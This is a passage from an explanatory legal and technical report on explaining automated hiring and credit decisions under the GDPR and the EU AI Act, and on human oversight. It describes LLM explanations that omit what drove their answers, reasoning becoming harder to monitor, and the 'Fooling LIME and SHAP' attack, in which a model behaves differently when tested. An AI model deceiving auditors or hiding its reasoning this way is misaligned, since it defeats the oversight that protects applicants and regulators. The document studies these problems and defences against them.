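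Other experiments plant a hint in a quiz question, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete explanation should mention it. Luo and colleagues tested two small models from 2026, which scored 23% and 12% after adjustment for answers that changed by chance. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often mention the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 87.5% for reasoning and 28.6% for answers across a set of open models. Both studies searched for keywords, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between reasoning and answers is too wide to result from the counting method.

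For an employer, this means the text better suited to a letter is also less complete. The fuller text may not be available. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of a model's reasoning, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

Unsound reasons are also common. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small models choose between possible answers to quiz questions and say what was missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. In the other cases, Rastogi added the fact and had the model choose again. In one set of tests, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second set with other models did not confirm the effect.

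Some evidence also supports self-explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so the hint tests may overstate the problem. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who read a model's explanations predicted its answers to altered questions more accurately. The explanations in Röber and colleagues' experiment on house prices gave no such benefit. A model's own account can therefore be useful for deciding what to test, though it is a poor substitute for testing.

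Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in the Institute's tests without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link this ability to better basic training, so it will probably keep growing. Judging a CV is easier than solving such problems, so a model may not need to write down any of its reasoning to do it.

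### Whether an unfaithful explanation could be enough

A fluent letter that misdescribes the model would not meet the GDPR standard. The Court of Justice requires controllers to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and reasons that had no effect on the result were not part of that procedure. Omissions are harder to judge, because the Court does not demand an exhaustive account. An employer could probably leave out a sentence in the application that barely affected the applicant's chances, but it would have to mention her sex if changing that would have reversed the result, because she is entitled to understand which of her data the employer used.

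An employer can test a model's explanation of a hiring decision by rerunning the model with one line of the CV changed. It cannot do this with a recruiter, who may also give tidy reasons for a decision made on instinct. An employer that puts the model's explanation in a letter without testing it does not know whether the explanation is true.

Applicants may not challenge an unfaithful letter. An applicant would notice if the employer wrote that she had no database experience when her CV lists five years of it, but not if the letter left out a reason for the decision. Metikoš's worry about soothing letters is especially relevant here, because a language model can write a persuasive one for every applicant at almost no cost.

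If a recruiter makes the decision and adopts the model's reasons, they become reasons for the decision. They then belong among the "main elements" that the employer must explain under Article 86, however badly they describe the model. The employer would still have to explain the role of the AI system, for instance that it chose which 20 of 300 CVs the recruiter saw. Goethals and colleagues presume that this includes explaining why the system produced an unfavourable output for the particular person. If they are right, the employer needs evidence about that person's application.

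### What the employer could offer instead

The employer can start with facts it knows for certain without relying on the model's explanation of its output: the instructions and criteria it gave the model, whether the model compared the applicant with others, how many times the model ran, and what a recruiter did with the result.

The employer can also report repeated tests with altered applications. Suppose the model recommends the applicant in 60 of 200 runs with her original CV, and in 90 of 200 runs without the sentence about her career break. The employer could then write that mentioning the break lowered her chance of being recommended from 45% to 30%. With only 20 runs per version, nine recommendations against six would be weak evidence, because chance alone often produces such a gap.

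These percentages would be embarrassing for an employer that had run the model only once, since she would have got through on three attempts out of ten. An employer would do better to run the model many times before deciding and use the overall result. The tests would then reflect the procedure it had used, provided it also kept the same model version and prompt.

Tests for discrimination need particular care because an average across many applicants can hide an effect on one of them, and a large difference between two scores may be due to chance. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes. But one model scored a CV 55 with such a surname and 78 with a different one, and differences also occurred in the opposite direction. Removing names is only a partial remedy, because other details can still hint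 at a person's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines this problem in anonymised CVs.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes everything in the prompt that the first model's explanation did not credit, and the first model then decides again. In the nursing example, this would remove the candidates' sex. On the quiz questions with hints, the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation mentioned rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. The employer has to do this before it decides, because if it waited until the applicant complained, it would be explaining a new decision instead of the one that rejected her.

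A simpler option is to have the model only mark each required qualification as present, absent or unclear, and to leave the decision to a published rule or a recruiter. The applicant could check every mark against her own CV. This check would be useful because models can miss absent qualifications. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, the models' rates of detecting the missing evidence ranged from 26% to 87%.

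## Checking whether an explanation is true

The person who receives an explanation usually has nothing to compare it with. CK, the woman in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, was an exception. She was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of a credit agency's assessment, but the agency later told the authorities that its automated rating had found her creditworthiness especially high. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that had to enforce her right to an explanation, called this an obvious contradiction and thought the agency's information was very probably untrue.

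The Vienna court reasoned more broadly that if people cannot check what a controller tells them, any controller can send false information, and the right to information becomes useless. It therefore asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can find out whether the decision was really based on it.

### The expert's list

To work out what the agency owed CK, the Vienna court appointed a university professor as its expert. The expert's opinion of February 2022 set out a minimum:

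- the data about her that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced her score
- the number the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same number

The last item would show her the neighbouring values. If the invented bank gave the same points to everyone with two to four years in the job, it would have to tell the applicant this and how many points people just outside that range receive. The expert also set two tests for the whole explanation. Putting CK's numbers into the formula had to produce her actual score, and the score had to make the conclusion about her understandable, which a "very good" score followed by a refusal does not.

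An explanation can pass both tests and still be false. Suppose the invented bank told its applicant that it adds 0.3 × income to 2 × years in the job and ignores debt. With her income of 30 and two years in the job, this gives 9 + 4 = 13, the same score as the real formula, so she would find nothing wrong if she checked the sum. She could discover that the explanation was false by checking it against another applicant's case. Someone with an income of 40, five years in the job and a debt of 4 scored 26, but the false formula gives 22.

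For this reason the expert also wanted comparison cases. The agency would have to list at least 100 scores it had issued with the same calculation in the six months before and after CK's, with the date and recipient of each. It would then document every case as fully as hers, or ask the court to pick at least 25 of them. It would have to justify any score that the formula did not predict. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

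A random sample of 25 cases is enough to expose a formula that is wrong for most people, but it is less likely to reveal a special rule applied to a few. If the agency scored one person in ten by a different rule, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. If the rule applied to one person in fifty, that chance would fall to about 40%, and even a sample of 100 would miss them all about 13% of the time. These figures assume that the agency does not choose the sample, which is a good reason to let the court choose it.

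### What the Court said about the contradiction

The CJEU addressed the contradiction without adopting the expert's list or requiring an explanation to contain enough for the recipient to verify it. If the agency had never sent CK the profile it made for the phone company, she could demand it under her right of access. If the profile differed from the favourable result the agency had reported, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the "actual" result.

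That duty helps only if somebody notices the difference. CK could notice it because a very good score was such an unlikely reason for refusing a cheap phone contract. If the agency had reported a mediocre score, she would have had no grounds for suspicion.

### Who reads the trade secret

The expert's scheme would have revealed the agency's formula and other people's data. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. According to Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2014, under the law before the GDPR, that protecting the score formula and its weights as trade secrets took priority over transparency.

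The CJEU gave neither interest priority. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the weighing should not leave the person with nothing. Austrian law had excluded access "as a rule" whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

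This means that someone other than the controller reads the formula, but not necessarily that anyone tests it. A judge who receives the formula in a sealed file learns what the agency says it used, but still needs something like the expert's comparison cases to find out whether the agency actually used that formula.

Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, doubts that authorities and courts, which he describes as badly overloaded, can examine large numbers of these files. He notes that Dutch courts had seldom accepted secrecy as a reason to withhold an explanation, and that Uber, Ola and X had all tried it unsuccessfully. The bank bunq won with a different argument, that an explanation would help people evade its fraud detection. The delay he expects is a real drawback, but without the procedure a company could decide for itself whether its secret was genuine, and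 the person would have to sue to get a second opinion.

### Models that behave differently under test

A standard explanation program can still mislead an inspector who has the model. LIME and SHAP, the common feature attribution methods, run the model on altered versions of a person's facts. Many of these versions describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a company could exploit this.

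1. Take real records, alter copies of them as the explanation program would, and label each record as real or artificial.
2. Train a second model to tell the two kinds apart.
3. Apply a discriminatory rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to records that look artificial.

The discriminatory rule then decides about people, while the explanation program mostly gets its answers from the harmless one. Slack and colleagues tried this on several datasets, including German credit data. Their systems decided real cases by race or sex alone, yet the explanations often named harmless inputs as the most important. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP. It doesn't require altering the explanation program, so a dishonest bank could run the unaltered program in front of an inspector.

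Slack and other colleagues did something similar in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* in 2021. Many programs look for a counterfactual by starting from the person's facts and moving in small steps towards approval. The researchers trained models so that slightly changing the starting point led the search to a much easier way to get approved. A lender could make that change for one group only. An auditor who searched from the unaltered facts would conclude that the lender treated the groups alike. In experiments on loan and crime data, some groups received advice that was up to 20 times easier to follow. Running the model on the suggested facts would not expose the trick, because the easy and the hard advice can both lead to approval.

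These early results show what a company could do, but there is no evidence that any lender has done it. A company may not need to go that far. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, that explanations added to a finished model are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. Accepted methods disagree even when used honestly, so there is no single correct answer that could prove a bank's choice of method wrong. They concluded that such explanations cannot provide the transparency the law is meant to ensure, and that other measures would often serve the law's aims better.

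Their argument is strong against feature scores but weaker against a single counterfactual, which an inspector with access to the model can confirm or refute by running it once. It hardly applies to a bank that discloses a short formula and uses it for everyone.

Researchers have since found partial defences. In 2023 Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer published *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, which describes a method for auditors who can query a model but cannot look inside it. The method compares the model's outputs for altered records with its outputs for similar real ones. If the model switches rules for the altered records, its outputs for them do not fit the pattern of its outputs for real ones. The method detected the 2020 attack and made LIME and SHAP explanations harder to manipulate.

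*ExpProof*, a 2025 paper by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, also addresses secrecy. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it. The company first commits to one model, then proves that each explanation came from running an agreed version of LIME on that model. This would stop the company from explaining one model and using another, and the Vienna court suspected something similar in CK's case. But a correct run of LIME on a model with two rules would still mislead, so an auditor would need both defences.

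### Checking the system before anyone asks

Another approach is to decide in advance what people must be able to know, and then check whether the system allows it. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, do this in formal logic. A hyperproperty is a property that one can only judge by comparing several possible runs of a system. They define knowledge in this way too: a person knows something if it is true in every run that would have looked the same to that person. Their strictest requirement is roughly this:

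at every moment, if the applicant gets no offer, there are characteristics α and β such that the applicant knows that applying with α and β would have led to an offer

In Finkbeiner and Siber's example, a recruiter wants a particular gender for a particular job and makes an offer only if both match. A woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If the recruiter's preference becomes visible after the decision, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If it stays hidden, the recruiter might, for all she knows, have wanted an accountant, so she knows only that something should have been different. They also define a weaker requirement, which this vaguer knowledge satisfies. Another version allows explanations that depend on what the recruiter could have done differently, for cases where the applicant could not have obtained the right qualification.

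Finkbeiner and Siber prove that, for any system with a finite number of states, a computer can decide whether the system meets such a requirement. The answer covers every possible run, whereas the Vienna expert's 25 cases are a sample. But the computer checks a mathematical description, and someone still has to confirm that it matches the system the company uses. A large credit model would also be far harder to describe and check than a recruiter with two preferences.

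The example also shows that an explainable system can be unfair, since a recruiter who openly selects by gender passes the strict test. Finkbeiner and Siber mention that the test could exclude counterfactuals in which the applicant's gender changes. The recruiter would then fail, because a woman rejected for her gender could not have got the offer by doing anything differently.

Their definition of knowledge also applies to CK. If the agency could have sent her the same letter after a quite different calculation, the letter did not give her knowledge of how the agency had scored her, even if every word was true.

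### What Austrian courts did next

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade body that represents credit agencies. The authority expected a high standard of answers, which had to address the individual case. A general description of scoring would probably not be enough. Companies that claimed secrecy would have to show the authority the secret, and those that withheld information or did not cooperate risked a fine.

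The Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025, in a case that began with a complaint in December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the credit agency had denied making automated decisions or holding specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that the agency had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 that meant "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy but, despite repeated requests, never gave the court the information it said was secret. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The procedure that Metikoš distrusts worked against the company in this case, but it took more than six years.

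Austria's highest administrative court has since made the right harder to use. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of someone who had asked a credit agency for an explanation in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up this person's score in 2019. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court thought this possibility was enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, following its own rulings since December 2025, held that there must have been a concrete decision that significantly affected the person, and that the lower court had not established one.

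That reading fits the wording of Article 22, but it means a person may have to show what another company did with the score before they can learn how the agency calculated it. The other company holds that evidence. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for a score is strongly influenced by it, unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption helps a person who knows they were refused but cannot prove why, though it would not help someone who cannot point to any decision.

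Austrian law makes it harder for a company to end a case with a late and incomplete answer. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025) accepts that supplying the information afterwards can make a case moot. But in that dispute the authority had explained why the new answer was still incomplete, so the court could not drop the case without deciding what information the company had to provide. The Court of Justice may also clarify the law further, since Kellner and Legath's *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (2025) reported another request for a preliminary ruling on automated credit scoring in December 2025.

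### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

In 2023, before the CJEU ruled, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not give a customer understandable reasons for automatically rejecting a credit card application. The fine was more than half of the €549,410 that the authority imposed on private organisations that year, according to BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank* dates the fine to 31 May 2023 and lists Article 15(1)(h) among the provisions the bank breached.

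Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine, of €492,000, on a financial company that had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not tell them enough. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) says that the company then worked hard to improve its process, which reduced the fine considerably, and that it accepted the penalty.

The GDPR is therefore easier to enforce than Article 86 of the AI Act, for which the Act itself sets no fine. But both companies gave too little information, which an authority can see by reading their letters. Neither authority's announcement mentions a detailed explanation that turned out to be false. Proving an explanation false would take the sort of investigation the Vienna expert described, so a company that weighs only the risk of a fine might prefer a plausible but inaccurate letter to an obviously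 incomplete one.

### Who can check what

An applicant can check a lot herself if the bank sends her its data and a short formula. To check anything beyond her own case, she needs help from people with more access.

| Who checks | What they can find out | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Whether the bank had her facts right, whether the sum works, whether the explanation contradicts the result | A false formula that happens to fit her case |
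| The data protection authority | What the controller claims is secret, and any other information it needs for its investigation | Whatever it lacks the time or skill to test |
| A court expert, under the Vienna scheme | Whether the formula also produces 25 or more other people's scores and, with access to the systems, how they calculate | A special rule that affects very few people |
| An auditor who can only send queries | Whether the answers are consistent and whether groups fare differently | Whether the same model decides real cases |
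| An auditor with the model and past records | Whether the model, run again, gives the decisions that people received | Decisions for which the company kept no records |

The data protection authority has the strongest legal position. Article 58 GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs, and its staff are bound to secrecy, so a company has little reason to fear that a competitor will see its formula. The applicant cannot make the bank accept an auditor of her choice. She can complain to the authority or go to court, where the judge may appoint an expert, but few people would do either over something as small as a phone contract.

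All the stronger checks depend on old records. The Vienna expert wrote in 2022 about a score the agency had calculated before October 2019. To reproduce it, the agency would have needed the formula and the data it held at the time on CK and at least 25 other people. If a company overwrites its model at every update and keeps only the final scores, even an expert with full access to its systems can test only its current model.

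## What the law asks of human oversight

Courts and authorities usually examine an automated decision only after someone complains. The AI Act requires human oversight so that people can catch errors while a high-risk system is in use. Its Article 14 will not bind the hypothetical bank before December 2027, but human involvement already matters to the bank because it helps determine whether Article 22 GDPR applies.

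### The five abilities

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot sell a carelessly built model and rely on loan officers to correct its errors.

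Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. A program that refuses loans with nobody present needs different measures from one whose score a loan officer reads alongside the applicant's bank statements. Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five things that overseers must be able to do.

| Ability | What it could mean for the bank's loan officer |
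|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Know that the formula ignores earlier jobs, and notice if refusals suddenly double |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that people tend to accept the score on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 13 means seven points below the threshold, not a 13% chance of repaying |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Approve the nurse with fifteen years at another hospital despite her score |
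| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt automatic refusals after a faulty update |

The second ability is unusual because it describes a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that to their knowledge no earlier EU rule had mentioned a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names automation bias but no other bias, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

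Naming only one bias could lead cautious providers to attach a warning of possible error to every output, which would encourage officers to reject correct scores as well as wrong ones. Officers would then refuse loans to some applicants whom the model had rightly approved. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this kind of error because it at least leaves the decision with a human.

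### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, and each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the same lookalikes fool both, the second reviewer catches none of the first one's mistakes. The word "separately" suggests that the checks should be independent, but under recital 73 it could be enough for the system's logs to record both checks, which would not show whether the second reviewer had already seen the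 first one's answer.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A person could therefore get two reviewers at a stadium but only one at a border, where a mistake may do more harm.

### The word "appropriate"

The Act uses "appropriate" throughout its rules on oversight and does not define it.

| Provision | What "appropriate" qualifies | What the provision leaves open |
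|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | The tools through which people interact with the system | Which tools the overseer needs |
| Article 14(3)(b) | Measures that the provider leaves to the deployer | How much the provider may leave |
| Article 14(4) | All five abilities ("as appropriate and proportionate") | How much of each ability is enough, and whether a system can do without one |
| Article 13(1) | The type and degree of transparency | How well the deployer must be able to understand the output |
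| Article 13(3) | Information about performance for particular groups ("when appropriate") | When the provider must supply it |
| Article 26(1) | The deployer's measures for following the instructions | Which measures the deployer must take |

Some vagueness is useful in a law that covers both exam marking and emergency calls. A stop button matters for a program that sends out refusals by itself, but adds little to one that calculates a score only when an officer requests it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) links the findings of the risk management process to what counts as appropriate and proportionate oversight. The provider runs that process, so it is the first to decide how much oversight its own product needs.

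A provider can use Article 14(4) to adjust the five abilities to its system, but not to justify a system that nobody can effectively oversee, since Article 14(1) requires providers to make effective oversight possible. The word "appropriate" in Article 14(1) qualifies only the tools, not this duty.

The phrase about measures left to the deployer may cause more disputes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for recruiters, which includes whether such measures are "appropriate and feasible". For example, a provider might instruct the employer to have someone read every rejected CV in full. That would be an excellent safeguard for 20 applications, but an employer with 3,000 would probably ignore the instruction, and the provider should have known this when writing it.

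### What the provider and the deployer each control

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. Under Article 13, it must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which the system could cause harm, and the oversight measures, including any aids for interpreting the output.

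Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this the deployer's only explicit oversight duty and notes that the Act is more prescriptive for providers. Other parts of Article 26 support this duty by requiring the deployer to monitor the system and suspend its use if it may pose a risk of the kind the Act covers. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though CK's dispute over her phone contract lasted years.

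The invented bank's loan officer can add at most five points to a score, so the nurse, with 13 points, cannot reach 20 however good her record is. If the software imposes that cap, its provider may have breached Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override the output "in any particular situation". If the software allows any change and the cap is the bank's own policy, the question is whether the officer has the "necessary authority" under Article 26. A bank that built its own program would have to comply with both articles.

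Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a chapter on Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and environment. The deployer largely determines the environment. An officer who must clear 200 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each, however well the screen is designed. The Act sets no minimum time, so an applicant would have to argue that an officer with this workload lacks the "necessary support".

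Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the division of duties because Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, although workload, fatigue and accountability at the workplace also cause it. They argue for reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control. This reading fits the text, since an overseer whom the bank never trained to recognise automation bias hardly has the "necessary training".

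### A result or an opportunity

Most of Article 14 is about making oversight possible. The system must be one that people "can" oversee, and they must be "enabled" to do the five things on the list. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) therefore reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. On a generous version of this reading, a provider has done enough if its software has a working override button and its manual has a page on automation bias, even if no loan officer ever uses the button.

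Laux and Ruschemeier reject that conclusion. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think a provider must find out whether its measures work, and a notice about automation bias is not enough. In their view, evidence that overseers relied too much on the output could help prove a breach.

Their argument is convincing against untested warnings, but it would go too far if it made every uncorrected error a breach, because oversight only has to "aim to" prevent or minimise risks. The wording best supports requiring the provider to be able to show that ordinary loan officers, following the instructions, can notice and correct serious errors.

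A breach of Article 14, like a breach of Article 26, can lead to a fine under the Act itself, but it is difficult to prove. If an officer confirms the nurse's refusal, the file doesn't show whether the officer deferred to the score or thought about her case and agreed with it. Laux and Ruschemeier write that a single decision will rarely be enough to show automation bias, and that rerunning the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, for example by checking time stamps for signs that officers were not paying attention.

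It may also be unclear what the overseer should have decided. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider says that its recruitment system invites women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may reasonably decide that the selection was fair. Its overseer must also apply EU discrimination law, which relies less on such percentages, so a result below the threshold does not prove that the overseer made a mistake.

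Another reason for caution about demanding results is Fink's view, as reported by Leiden University, that humans are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can give affected people a hearing. She wants organisations to define the purpose of oversight in advance and match it to tasks people can perform. An official who is formally responsible for a decision but lacks the time or understanding to influence it has, in her words, been set up for failure. The nurse might benefit more from a ten-minute conversation about her career than from a second check of the score.

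### Human involvement under the GDPR

The prohibition in Article 22 GDPR does not apply if a person plays a meaningful part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act still applies to a credit-scoring system in that case, because the system stays high-risk however many people review its output.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes two oversight roles. A human "in the loop" must act before any decision takes effect. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in, but the system does not wait. Article 22 seems to call for the first role, while an overseer under Article 14 has the second. The paper argues that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than someone who routinely signs every decision.

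Article 14 might even allow oversight in which no one reviews individual cases. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal blog In Principle, describes a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the results stay within a defined level of parity. Even if this satisfied the AI Act, a program alone would still decide each employee's pay, and Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if the effect on the employee was serious enough.

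The GDPR's threshold gives controllers a reason to add a nominal reviewer. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a week, an employee who clicks "confirm" after 20 seconds can process them all in under six hours. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 333 hours, a week's work for about nine full-time employees. If both counted as human involvement, few banks would pay for the longer review.

Under the guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party revised in February 2018, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which an officer who sees only "13, refuse" could not do. When controllers assess the impact of their processing, they should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

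The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard on 4 April 2023 in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that humans had made these decisions, because members of a specialist team had investigated and two of them had to agree. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge. The court also ordered Ola to explain its automated use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles.

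The court in the Uber ruling held the company's thin evidence against it, which matters because the drivers could not see what the team did. The ruling also shows that adding a second reviewer does not make a superficial review adequate. Mike draws a similar lesson from decisions in several countries, concluding that review is merely rubber-stamping if the reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

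Since SCHUFA, a decision that draws strongly on an automated score may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human reviewer has real authority over it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. The Court of Justice looks at the whole process of granting a loan, while the AI Act concerns how the provider and deployer set up oversight.

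The AI Act also gives providers an incentive to exaggerate a human's role, though not for credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk status, among others, certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that only "supports" them, and that providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. They suggest providers should first have to check their systems against the safeguards on automation bias.

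### When the reviewer cannot know the reason

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice explained why opaque systems can make human review ineffective. The case concerned a directive under which authorities screen airline passengers' booking data for links to terrorism and serious crime. A program compares the data with databases and predetermined criteria, and an official must individually review each match before anyone acts on it. This review was needed because at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

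The Court held that "pre-determined" criteria rule out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It added that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That could make the individual review pointless and deprive passengers of an effective remedy, especially if they wanted to challenge the result as discriminatory. Member states therefore had to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and authorities had to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the program's.

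The ruling interprets the wording of one directive, so it does not ban self-learning systems from other uses. Its reasoning about review applies more widely, but with less force where the reviewer has other evidence. A loan officer can read the nurse's employment history and see that the score is misleading without knowing how the model works. A border official who sees a match and an ordinary booking has almost nothing to check the match against. The official then needs to know the reason for the match to review it, and the passenger needs to know the reason to challenge it.

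### The draft standard and the missing guidelines

Providers who want more precise instructions are waiting for a European standard. In its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for one that covers every element of Article 14. The request is much more detailed on accuracy, which providers will have to measure and validate reliably. Its section on human oversight is two sentences long and does not mention measurement. A general clause calls for objectively verifiable criteria in all the standards, but only "where applicable".

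The request does not cover Article 26, so a bank could follow the finished standard closely without gaining any presumption that its loan officers have enough authority or time. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and ideally to hold deployers to it as well. The Commission chose a more cautious benchmark, accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental.

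The draft standard on human oversight has changed number. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still placed human oversight in prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. By May 2026, that draft covered only logging, according to the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted public comments until 7 October.

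The new draft distinguishes reviews after the event, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also covers how quickly overseers must react and what happens when they are overloaded. One clause treats testing for automation bias separately from making people aware of it, which is closer to Laux and Ruschemeier's position than a warning alone would be. For biometric identification, the draft covers technical barriers against using unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other, so it could settle the doubt about the two log entries.

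According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after the standards bodies adopt it, and only standards whose references appear in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards may not be ready until April 2027, so the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case they are late.

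Official guidelines on the high-risk duties are also missing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) promise separate guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, are also preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act relates to the GDPR. In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, expected these joint guidelines later in the year. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

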